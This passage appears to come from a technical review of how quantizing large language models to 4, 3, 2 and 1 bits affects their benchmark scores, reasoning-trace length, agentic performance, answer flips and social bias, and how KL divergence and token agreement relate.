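where Q is the new noise the layer adds and G is its gain. A gain above 1 amplifies the inherited error, and a gain below 1 damps it. Small differences in gain add up over many layers. If each of 30 layers adds 0.01, the final noise is 0.30 with a gain of exactly 1, 0.66 with a gain of 1.05 and 0.16 with a gain of 0.95.

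In the 3-bit Qwen3 models, error inherited from earlier layers made up the largest share of the total at nearly every depth. The 0.6B and 1.7B models amplified it through their middle layers. The larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or damped it slightly, and they added less new noise in most layers. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding, described above, that the errors of successive layers in a trained model partly cancel.

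To test whether the ratio tracks performance, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of copies that differed in one respect. The copy with the higher ratio also had higher retention in 98% of pairs that differed in bit-width and in 87% to 89% of pairs that differed in method. For pairs that differed in model size, this held in 88% to 89% when they summarized the ratio using typical channels, but in only 48%, no better than chance, when they used one total over the whole model. The account of size is therefore less secure than the account of bit-width. The evidence is also correlational, since the team did not alter the gain or the alignment to see whether scores changed.

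### What changes at 2 bits

The same team argues in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) that models fail in a different way at 2 bits than at 4. They gave simple factual prompts to copies of Llama-3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ. When the 4-bit copy got a fact wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top few candidates. In the 2-bit copy, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the copy tended to produce common words such as "the".

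They then copied intermediate values from the original model into the quantized copies. At 4 bits, restoring the values for the subject of the question in an early layer often brought back the right answer, so the later layers still worked. At 2 bits, restoring them had little effect. The feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, were activating mostly the wrong units. The 1% of units that responded most strongly had an overlap of only about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those in the original. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion weights showed the same two patterns.

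This describes 2-bit copies made with common methods, and better methods can avoid much of the collapse. Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026), in *GSQ*, present a method that repeatedly tries alternative levels for each weight and keeps those that best reproduce the original's outputs. They compared it with GPTQ and with QTIP, a more complex method that encodes weights jointly instead of one at a time. Their tests are five multiple-choice sets on which guessing averages 35%. Subtracting that from their averages gives these retention figures for two Llama-3.1 models:

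| Method | 8B, 3 bits | 70B, 3 bits | 8B, 2 bits | 70B, 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTQ | 62% | 95% | 7% | 51% |
| GSQ | 96% | 98% | 87% | 92% |
| QTIP | 98% | 98% | 90% | 96% |

The stored sizes are nearly equal, at 2.25 bits per weight for 2-bit GPTQ, 2.13 for GSQ and 2.00 for QTIP. So 2 bits can hold most of what these models need for such tests, and the 7% for GPTQ results from its failure to find good values for the weights. However, the tests mostly measure common sense, which survives quantization best.

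### Models with hundreds of billions of weights

Most of the models discussed so far are small by current standards. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each with 671 billion weights. They are V3, an updated V3 from March 2025 (V3-0324), and the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek distributes them in an 8-bit format, FP8, which serves as the reference. The scores are weighted averages over nine benchmarks and are not corrected for guessing.

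| File | Size | Bits per weight | V3 | V3-0324 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8 original | 670 GB | 8 | 75.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Q4_K_M | 377 GB | 4.82 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Q3_K_M | 298 GB | 3.81 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| DQ3_K_M (the team's own mixture) | 281 GB | 3.59 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 85.5 |
| Q2_K_L | 228 GB | 2.91 | 68.7 | 71.5 | |
| UD-Q2_K_XL (Unsloth) | 212 GB | 2.70 | | | 85.0 |

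The 4-bit and 3-bit copies lost at most 2% of the original's score. Differences that small may not be real, especially because the team ran the copies itself but used commercial online services to run the originals.

The standard 2-bit file did much worse. Its average score understates the loss because three large multiple-choice exams carry more than half the weight. V3 fell only from 88.1% to 84.3% on MMLU, but from 38.3% to 15.4% on the AIME math contest. V3-0324 fell from 57.9% to 31.3% on AIME and from 60.5% to 46.8% on GPQA Diamond.

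Unsloth's 2-bit file of R1 is smaller still, yet it lost less than 1% on average and less than 2 points on AIME. The two files distribute their bits differently. These models are mixtures of experts: most of their weights sit in parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Unsloth's file stores nearly all the expert weights at 2 bits and keeps the attention layers, which every token uses, at 4 to 6 bits. The standard file cuts most of the attention matrices to 2 or 3 bits. Zhao and colleagues did not test both ways of distributing bits on the same model, so some of the difference in loss may come from R1 itself.

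In 2026 Dadgarnia and colleagues quantized Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights. Its developer, Moonshot, already releases it in a 4-bit format that takes about 4.5 bits per weight. The researchers reduced the experts to 2.13 bits per weight and left the other weights unchanged, which took 24 hours on one machine with eight processors. The copy scored close to the original on AIME but fell from 89.3% to 76.6% on GPQA Diamond, retaining 80% of the original's score after correcting for guessing. On LiveCodeBench it scored 69.4%, compared with 61.4% for the original. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model by 8 points, and the original scored below its published figure, so the test conditions probably lowered the original's score.

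Much of the science loss may come from the calibration text, which was mostly math and code. With a broader mix of text, a 2-bit copy of the next version, Kimi-K2.6, scored 83.2% on GPQA Diamond against 87.2% for its original, or 93% retention. In a controlled test on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, broader calibration text raised the 2-bit copy's GPQA Diamond score from 70.7% to 76.8%, against 83.8% for the original, and left its AIME score unchanged.

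Losses were larger on tasks that require a series of actions. On the five parts of AgentBench, which include database queries, web shopping and a text adventure, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 56.2. A copy at 2.37 bits averaged 48.4, and an Unsloth copy of similar size averaged 45.6.

Closed frontier models may well be at least as large as these. If they respond to quantization the same way, which is an inference, a 4-bit copy would lose very little and a carefully quantized 2-bit copy would still be strong.

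### Do larger models tolerate quantization better?

Larger models generally lose less capability between 4 and 3 bits than smaller ones. The Qwen3 results show this from 0.6B to 14B, and the Llama results extend it to 70B. A 3-bit GPTQ copy of the 70B Llama model keeps 95% of the original's capability, compared with 62% for the 8B model.

An earlier study by the same team as the Qwen3 results puts a price on the missing bit. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to GPTQ copies of Qwen3. With calibration and group size fixed, it reduces to

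−ln(accuracy above chance) ∝ N^−0.359 × (log₂ B)^−1.067

where N is the number of weights, B is the number of bits, and accuracy above chance runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the left side by 1.28, and so does halving the number of weights. By this estimate a 3-bit 8B model performs about as well as a 4-bit 4B model. On reasoning tests the missing bit costs slightly more, equivalent to shrinking the model by a factor of 2.2.

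The formula also implies that, at least with GPTQ, a 4-bit model outperforms a 3-bit model that has the same file size and a third more weights. Between 16 bits and 4, the 4-bit model with more weights does better at a given file size. In the data engineering tests, the 4-bit Qwen 3.5 9B was smaller on disk and more accurate than the 16-bit 4B model.

At 2 bits, the advantage of size depends on the quantization method, and with the simplest methods it disappears, at least up to 14B. In *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026), Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B score 52.6%, 62.0% and 68.6% before quantization, but all three fall to between 32% and 34% at 2 bits with round-to-nearest or AWQ. The 70B Llama kept half its ability under 2-bit GPTQ, so the 14B limit partly reflects where Zhou and colleagues stopped testing. Their formula study also found that 2-bit models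 of 4B and above could recover much of their knowledge, though not their reasoning, with smaller groups and more calibration data, while models under 2B collapsed whatever the settings.

The effect of model size is clearer in files that are labeled 2-bit but use about 3 bits per weight. Dadgarnia and colleagues tested Unsloth's Q2_K files of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three hard benchmarks. Neither original model averages near chance on these benchmarks. The average fell from 61.1 to 35.0 for the 4B model and from 65.2 to 50.0 for the 8B model.

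Better methods shrink larger models' advantage. At 3 bits, QTIP leaves the 8B and 70B Llama models equal at 98%. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't guarantee protection either. In *ProQuant* (2026), three existing methods cut one such model's math test score from 95.4% to between 40% and 52% at 2.5 bits, while the paper's own method kept it at 93.2%. *Beyond 4 bits* found that at 2 bits the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 could still write good answers, but OLMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, did about as badly as ordinary models.

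*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) provides a counterexample at very small scale. A standard model with 730 million weights lost more than one with 194 million. The experiment kept the weights at 8 bits and also quantized the activations, so it is weak evidence about 3-bit files.

How a model was trained also affects how much it loses. Llama-3-8B is slightly larger than Llama-2-7B and more capable, but at 3 bits with GPTQ it keeps 67.5% against the older model's 81.6%. One common explanation is that newer models train on far more text and store more in each weight. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) disputes this. The researchers followed open models of up to 32 billion weights through training and found that quantization error grew when developers lowered the learning rate, the size of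 each training step, largely regardless of how much text the model had been trained on. Their own training runs showed that different settings could make a model easier to quantize. Outsiders rarely know those settings for a closed model, so its size alone is weak evidence of how much capability it would keep at 3 bits.

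## Do quantized models still reason and write code as well?

At 4 bits, quantized models mostly still reason and write code as well as the originals. Carefully made 4-bit copies of reasoning models usually lose a point or two on hard math, science and programming tests, which is often too little to measure. At 3 bits, small models lose a lot, large ones usually lose a few points, and the copies tend to write longer reasoning traces. Quantization can lower scores more on tasks with many steps than on single questions.

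### How one error spreads through a long trace

Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so if a copy generates one token that differs from the original's, everything after it may differ too. A longer trace has more tokens where this can happen.

Suppose a copy makes a fatal slip with probability p at each token, and nothing can repair it. The chance that a trace of n tokens contains no slip is then

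(1 − p)^n

If a model makes an average of one error per 100,000 tokens, it will finish a 500-token answer without an error 99.5% of the time, but a 20,000-token reasoning trace only 82% of the time.

A real reasoning trace can survive many changed tokens. In the 4-bit model that Chen and colleagues studied, the first-ranked token differed from the original model's at 8% to 13% of positions. If more than a tiny fraction of those changes were fatal, the copy would almost never solve a hard math problem. Most of them probably swap one reasonable continuation for another. A reasoning model can also correct a mistake, although this takes more tokens. So quantization could make a copy slower to reach an answer without making it wrong more often.

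### Losses on math, science and code

Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic study of quantized reasoning models in 2025. Most of the models they tested had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 of its outputs. They also tested QwQ-32B, a Qwen model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The latest version of the paper adds Qwen3-8B and keeps the main conclusions.

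The tests were GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and three sets of math problems. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH-500 has competition problems of mixed difficulty, and AIME-120 combines four years of AIME papers to reduce noise. The table gives the average score of each 16-bit original and the change, in points, after quantizing only the weights.

| Model | Original | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, AWQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
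| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −16.6 | −10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −6.8 | −4.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.9 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.7 | −3.4 | −1.6 | −13.4 | −27.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.1 | −2.6 | −3.3 | −7.2 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −5.2 | −2.2 |

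Liu and colleagues count a loss of up to 1% as lossless and describe 4-bit weights as nearly lossless. That description is about right for the Qwen models and slightly too favorable for the Llama ones. At 3 bits, the smallest model loses more than 10 points with either method. The loss depends on more than size, though, because the 70B Llama student loses more at 3 bits than the 14B Qwen student does.

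Quantization hurts programming somewhat more than the averages suggest. On LiveCodeBench, 12 of the 14 four-bit copies in the table scored below their originals, and the average loss across all 14 was about 2 points. None of these differences would mean much alone, but together they suggest a small real loss. At 3 bits, the losses ranged from 3 to 16 points. Even so, a 3-bit copy of either 32B model beats the 16-bit 7B student on LiveCodeBench by about 17 points while taking up about the same space, roughly 14.5 GB.

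Quantized models lose more accuracy on harder problems. Liu and colleagues report losses on AIME up to four times those on GSM8K, and some of their individual results show a wider gap. The 3-bit AWQ copy of the 7B student, for example, lost 15 points on AIME and 2.4 on GSM8K. The cause may be that errors build up over a long trace, since AIME problems need far more tokens, or that AIME problems are harder. The study can't separate the two explanations. A model can lose some ability and still solve problems that were easy for it, whatever the length of its answers.

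Quantizing the activations and attention cache, which exist only at run time, lowers scores further. Storing weights, activations and cache all at 8 bits lowered scores by less than 1 point with the best method for each model. Storing all three at 4 bits lowered the 32B student's score by 2.3 points with the best method and 12.2 with MXFP4, and the two smallest students lost more than 10 points with every method. Quantizing only the cache to 4 bits did little harm to the larger models. With one popular method, it lowered the 7B student's score from 63.3 to 6.3, because some constants that this model adds to its keys and values are huge outliers. A different method lowered the score by only 1.7 points. A score as low as 6.3 usually points to a bad match between method and model, and a competent user would notice and switch methods.

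### Do models trained by reinforcement learning lose more?

Liu and colleagues conclude that distilled reasoning models tolerate quantization better than models trained by reinforcement learning. When quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while the distilled 32B model lost 10. They speculate that distilled models pick up general reasoning habits from their teacher, while reinforcement learning produces specialized behavior that is easier to disrupt.

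If true, this would matter for closed frontier models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the result depends on the quantization method. With GPTQ at 3 bits, QwQ lost less than 1 point on AIME, while the distilled model lost about 4, and QwQ also lost less on average across the five tests. QwQ again lost less than the distilled model when the best method quantized weights, activations and cache to 4 bits. The comparison also includes only one model of each type. It is weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model fragile, and even weaker evidence about models that nobody outside the developer has quantized.

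### Newer models and longer traces

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) measured both the accuracy of quantized models and the length of their reasoning traces. It tested the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B; the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion weights per token. The six reasoning tests were AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, BBH (a mixture of multi-step puzzles) and MBPP (basic Python exercises). Trace growth is the percentage change in average trace length on each test, averaged over the six tests.

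| Copy | 4B score | 4B trace growth | 30B score | 30B trace growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 original | 72.5 | | 74.8 | |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 61.2 | +43% | 75.6 | +43% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6 | +12% | 74.6 | +4% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2 | +8% | 74.1 | +14% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 70.7 | +6% | 77.3 | +4% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1 | +49% | 74.7 | +19% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7 | +276% | 68.4 | +33% |
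| 3 bits, HQQ | 55.4 | +292% | 64.4 | +60% |

(HQQ is a method that needs no calibration data.)

The scores broadly agree with the earlier study. 4-bit copies stay close to their originals, except when the small model is quantized by simple rounding. At 3 bits, the loss depends heavily on the quantization method. The damage may not show up on tests that need little reasoning. The 3-bit AWQ copy of the 4B model lost 27 points on the reasoning tests but only 3 on a group of commonsense and general knowledge tests.

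Lian and colleagues used small samples, with 100 questions from each test except AIME, which has 30, and ran each question once. If a copy and its original differ on 15% of questions, the difference between their six-test averages has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Most of the 4-bit differences are smaller than that, including the 30B model's apparent 2.5-point improvement under HQQ, but most of the 3-bit losses are larger.

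The team also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the top-ranked token. This makes a run repeatable, but a single run may still be unrepresentative, because a tiny change in the weights can produce a different trace. Greedy decoding may also lengthen traces in damaged models, because a model that starts to repeat itself has no random choice to break the loop.

The programming results need particular care. The original Qwen3-4B scored only 15% on LiveCodeBench, while one of its 3-bit copies scored 34% and an older 7B student tested by Liu and colleagues scored 35%. Quantization does not double a model's programming ability, so the test set-up probably rejected correct answers from the original. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that a third model, Phi-4, scored zero on LiveCodeBench because of a formatting mismatch. The MBPP results look more reliable. The original Qwen3-4B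 scored 92%, its 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies scored 90% and 94%, and its 3-bit copies scored between 41% and 91%, depending on the method.

### What is in the extra tokens

The 276% figure is a little misleading as a typical case because it is a plain average of six percentages, one of which, on MBPP, is 957%. Without MBPP, the average is 140%. MBPP consists of exercises meant for beginners, yet traces on it went from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600. A minority of very long traces could produce this increase even if the rest barely lengthened. If 82 traces out of 100 stayed at 5,000 tokens and 18 ran to 250,000, close to the model's limit, the average would be 49,100. To a user, the copy would then usually work but sometimes hang.

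With GPTQ, where the growth is milder, most MBPP traces had more steps at 3 bits than with the original model. More of the steps also repeated other steps. Lian and colleagues counted a step as repeated if a second model judged it close in meaning to another step in the same trace. They also describe more self-doubt and rechecking, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify". Some of the measured repetition may be due to length, since a step in a longer trace has more other steps to resemble.

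At least some of the extra length occurs in traces that reach right answers. The team split the 30B model's questions by whether the original had answered correctly. Traces grew more, and more consistently, on the questions the original got right, and some copies even wrote less on the others. This is evidence against the idea that quantization only prolongs failed attempts, but it isn't conclusive, because the copy may have failed on some of the questions that the original solved. Migdał made a cleaner comparison between the nominally 2-bit file of Qwen3.8 27B and the BF16 original, using only tasks that both solved. The 2-bit file wrote about a quarter more tokens.

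Longer reasoning traces reduce the time saved by quantization. Qwen3-4B generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, but the BBH test took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 at 16. With GPTQ, the traces on that test grew by 28%, which would cancel most of the speed gain. The effect can be worse on a busy server because long traces delay other requests. When Lian and colleagues lengthened the 30B model's traces by 10%, the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible word rose from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds.

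Simple remedies worked poorly. Telling the 4-bit GPTQ copy of the 4B model not to restate earlier steps cut its MBPP traces by 30%, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Penalizing repeated tokens also shortened traces, but often reduced the number of right answers.

Better calibration text helped much more. For a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B, replacing Wikipedia text with math reasoning written by the original model raised the average score from 28% to 65% and cut the average reasoning trace from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. With a similar change of calibration text, a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Liu and colleagues' 1.5B student rose from 28.3 to 38.1, but an AWQ copy rose only from 32.8 to 34.6. Both teams therefore calibrated GPTQ on reasoning traces for their main results. A 3-bit copy calibrated on generic text may reason much worse than those results suggest, but recalibrating it takes little effort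 for anyone who can run the original. *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs* found that further training of Qwen3-8B can recover still more, even at 2 bits.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The 2025 and 2026 studies appear to conflict. Liu and colleagues state in the summary of the 2025 study that quantized models do not write longer outputs, while the 2026 study is about how they do. Most of the conflict disappears when bit-width is taken into account. In the body of their paper, Liu and colleagues limit the claim to copies that lose little accuracy. They too saw longer outputs at 3 bits, and with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, especially from the 1.5B model.

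For ordinary 4-bit copies, leaving out those made by simple rounding, Lian and colleagues report 42 comparisons (seven copies on six tests), and the copy wrote more than the original in 32 of them. However, much of the growth comes from BBH and MBPP, which Liu and colleagues did not use. On the four kinds of test the studies share, average growth is between 1% and 11%, and below 5% for five of the seven copies. A difference that small could easily be missed on a chart of trace lengths, so the studies probably measured the same small effect.

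Model size explains part of the pattern at 3 bits but not at 4. With 3-bit AWQ, the 4B model wrote 276% more and the 30B model 33% more, which fits the earlier finding that the smallest model was affected most. At 4 bits, the 30B model's traces grew more than the 4B model's with AWQ but less with GPTQ and HQQ.

The measured growth in trace length at 3 bits also depends on the evaluator's token limit. Liu and colleagues stopped every output at 32,768 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B averaged 61,590 tokens on LiveCodeBench, nearly twice that limit, so their setup could not have recorded an average that long. They also sampled tokens with some randomness, which may have ended loops in some traces.

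The effect of model type is harder to judge. Lian and colleagues point out that the earlier work measured trace length in a limited setting of distilled models. That may matter, but the two studies share no models and also differ in sampling and length limits. Testing this would require running both kinds of model under the same conditions.

Longer reasoning also seems to help quantized copies less than it helps the originals. Liu and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding the word "wait" whenever they were about to stop, or for less time by cutting them off. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the reasoning, up to a point, but it rose more slowly in the quantized copies. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate as the reasoning continues.

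### Tasks with many steps

Models now do much of their practical work as agents, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Lian and colleagues tested copies quantized with GPTQ on the multi-turn part of BFCL, which measures whether a model calls software functions correctly over a conversation.

| Model | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |
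| Qwen3-30B | 55.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

At 3 bits, the 30B model lost almost 9 points on the agent test, though it had lost essentially nothing on the six reasoning tests. The 4B model lost 21 points, compared with 5 on the reasoning tests. The number of tool calls hardly changed, so the copies were not stopping early or making many aimless calls. Part of the loss may come from the test's limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens per step, since copies that reason for longer will reach it more often. Dadgarnia and colleagues found that 2-bit copies of the much larger Kimi-K2.5 also scored noticeably lower on agent tasks.

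In the most useful recent test of agentic programming, Migdał's from August 2026, a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B matched the BF16 original on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both versions ran at the highest reasoning setting, with three hours for each task and room for 98,000 tokens. Both also kept the attention cache at 16 bits, so only the weights differed.

A test of 89 tasks can easily miss a loss of a few points, but the result rules out the collapse that would occur if errors built up unchecked over a long session.

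On Terminal-Bench, the nominally 2-bit file scored noticeably lower, though still at about the level of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public leaderboard. It took about as many turns as the original on the tasks it solved. It lost less on single questions, scoring only slightly below the others on GPQA Diamond and losing nothing on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The loss grew roughly with the length of the work. IFBench needed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning and GPQA Diamond about 8,000, while a Terminal-Bench task can run for many turns. But these tests differ in much more than length, so this pattern is only suggestive.

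*benchmarking coding models* (June 2026), a study on a personal blog, tested the earlier Qwen3.6-27B as a coding agent on fixed hardware. The official 8-bit version scored higher than the 16-bit original. A 4-bit AWQ copy made by volunteers scored close to the original, and slightly higher when each model had two attempts per task. Both leads are probably noise, and neither copy seems to have lost much coding ability.

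### The collapse at 1 bit

Migdał also tried files labeled 1-bit, and even the best of them was useless on these benchmarks. Its score on GPQA Diamond was already near chance and fell with longer reasoning, which normally raises a model's score. This fits the account of compounding errors, since a model that can't reason coherently makes more mistakes the longer it continues. Some long traces may also have ended without an answer.

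This maker's files for this model stop being useful somewhere between 3.2 bits per weight (the "2-bit" file) and 1.8 (the smallest "1-bit" file). Those numbers do not apply to other models. The 2-bit copies of Kimi-K2.5 and K2.6 described above, which were made with a better method and have far more weights, held up well on GPQA Diamond.

### Copies behind commercial services

Many people rent a model from a company that hosts it, and the host often chooses the precision. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many hosts, publishes scores for each host. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) lists those for DeepSeek V4 Flash in September 2026. DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on TAU-Bench Airline, a test of tool use in customer service. All 31 other hosts scored lower on both. Most were 5 to 7 points behind on tool use, and the worst scored 75.3%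 on GPQA Diamond and 58.4% on TAU-Bench Airline.

Quantization may not be the cause of the differences between hosts. The hosts nominally serve the same weights, but they also differ in their software, including the code that turns a model's text into tool calls, and a bug there can fail a task that the model got right. The scores are also too noisy to show small differences reliably. One run of GPQA Diamond has a margin of error of about 4 points at a score of 90%, and one run of the standard Airline test, which has only 50 tasks, has a margin of about 11 points at 80%. OpenRouter averages its results over 32 days, which should reduce the random error, and a gap of 15 or 20 points is real. But a good 4-bit copy would be expected to lose only 1 or 2 points, and a gap that small would be hard to detect.

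*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* comes closer to isolating the effect of precision. It compared the developer's 8-bit version of GLM 5.2 with 4-bit versions that other hosts had made after training. The 4-bit versions used 6% more tokens per problem, and some outputs reached the length limit without a usable answer, so a host with a lower listed price could cost more per answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer trained it for 4-bit weights, behaved much more consistently across hosts. Lian and colleagues measured a similar increase in tokens at 4 bits on their own hardware, although differences between the hosts' software could account for some of the 6%.

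## What losses do average scores hide?

A quantized copy can match the original's average score while getting different questions right. It can also do well on the usual tests, which are mostly short and in English, but worse on obscure facts, other languages or long documents. The largest losses are on long inputs, where some 4-bit copies fail badly and others hardly change. Some differences between a copy and its original aren't losses, though, and some reported losses come from how researchers scored the test.

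### Answers that flip

Suppose an original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Its quantized copy gets 8 of those 60 wrong but gets 8 of the other 40 right. Both models score 60%, so retention is 100%, even though 16 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for these changes in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused very few flips.

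Gains nearly match losses, even though a wrong answer on a four-choice test has only one right choice to change to, because models usually favor their right answers by a wider margin. When Llama-2-70B was right on MMLU, its first choice led the second by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding errors overturn a narrow lead more easily, so 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes, a popular software library, changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. A wrong answer that changes becomes right a little over a third of the time. For a model with 60 right answers out of 100, that means 3 lost and about 2 gained.

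Whether flips matter depends on who is using the copy. A company that has tested the original and wants a drop-in replacement may care about every changed answer. For someone who steals a copy, the 8 gained answers make up for the 8 lost ones. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are also a sign of damage, because copies with more flips did worse in a two-turn dialogue test that GPT-4 graded. But heavier quantization could cause both the flips and the poor dialogue. Two runs of the original will differ on some answers, so a fair count would subtract those flips.

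### Changes in social bias

Flips are also common on tests of social bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten open-weight models of up to 14 billion weights with 50 quantized copies on 13 datasets. On a dataset of multi-turn conversations, 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. The same was true of 13% to 14% of responses on two datasets with fixed answer options.

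Most changes occurred where the original model was uncertain. High-uncertainty responses changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2% on most datasets. When the researchers trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause, although the training may have altered other things too. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

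The 21% figure is less reliable than the others because a classifier labeled the free-text responses. On some datasets, only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real.

A steady overall score can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. Hua and colleagues emphasize a wider range, from −14.1% to +18.6%, but it combines results from two models.

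Counting changes in only one direction can mislead. Rath (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found that 6% to 21% of a model's unbiased answers became stereotypical after quantization to 3 bits. That figure alone is not enough to conclude that the copies were more biased overall, because other answers may have changed from stereotypical to unbiased.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found a larger difference between types of test than between bit-widths. Versions of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits down to 1.13 bits per weight all scored about 97% on multiple-choice bias questions. In open-ended answers scored by an independent judge model, the 4-bit version offered a stereotype 23.8% of the time and the 1-bit version 26.6%, a difference small enough to be noise on 320 prompts. With a judge from the same model family as the copies, the rates were 4.2% and 7.8%, so the 1-bit rate was nearly double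 the 4-bit rate. Quantization may therefore have added little to an existing bias that the multiple-choice test missed.

### Token agreement and KL divergence

Makers of quantized files often report token agreement, which considers only the top-ranked token. Another common measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares all the probabilities:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability the original gives a token and q is the probability the copy gives it. The evaluator averages this over many positions in a text. A KL of zero means identical predictions.

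The two measures can disagree at a single position. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the copy gives them 80% and 20%, KL is 0.037 but the top token stays the same. If the original gives them 51% and 49% and the copy gives them 49% and 51%, KL is 0.0008 but the top token changes.

Over a whole text, KL and the share of changed tokens are closely related. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open-weight models. The share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter roughly halves the number of changed tokens. The exact relation varied fourfold between models and texts, which makes KL figures from different reports hard to compare. When two copies came from different models and texts, the one with the lower KL had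 more changed tokens 11% of the time, compared with 0.2% for copies of one model tested on one text. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was more consistently related to the share of changed tokens and on average nearly equalled it.

These figures don't measure capability. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL (0.10) and nearly the same share of changed tokens on grade-school math problems. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Both copies were made by pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, but the same could happen with quantization because neither measure separates harmless changes from harmful ones.

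Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, is a prominent case. Its original already stores most weights in 4 bits and takes up 1.56 TB. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide gives these figures for smaller files (the bits per weight follow from the file sizes):

| File | Size | Bits per weight | Token agreement | Average KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UD-IQ1_S | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 0.56 |
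| UD-IQ1_M | 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 0.48 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 0.38 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.18 |

Unsloth calls token agreement "accuracy", so its 78.9% could be mistaken for a test score. If every token had an independent 78.9% chance of agreeing, all 32 tokens in a passage would agree 0.05% of the time (0.789^32), compared with 4% at 90.4% agreement. In practice disagreements tend to cluster, so more passages would match in full. Passages that don't match may still be correct, because the copy can word the same answer differently.

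Unsloth concedes that agreement on one token is a poor guide to real use. It now also compares 32-token continuations of 300 prompts to measure how quickly two texts diverge.

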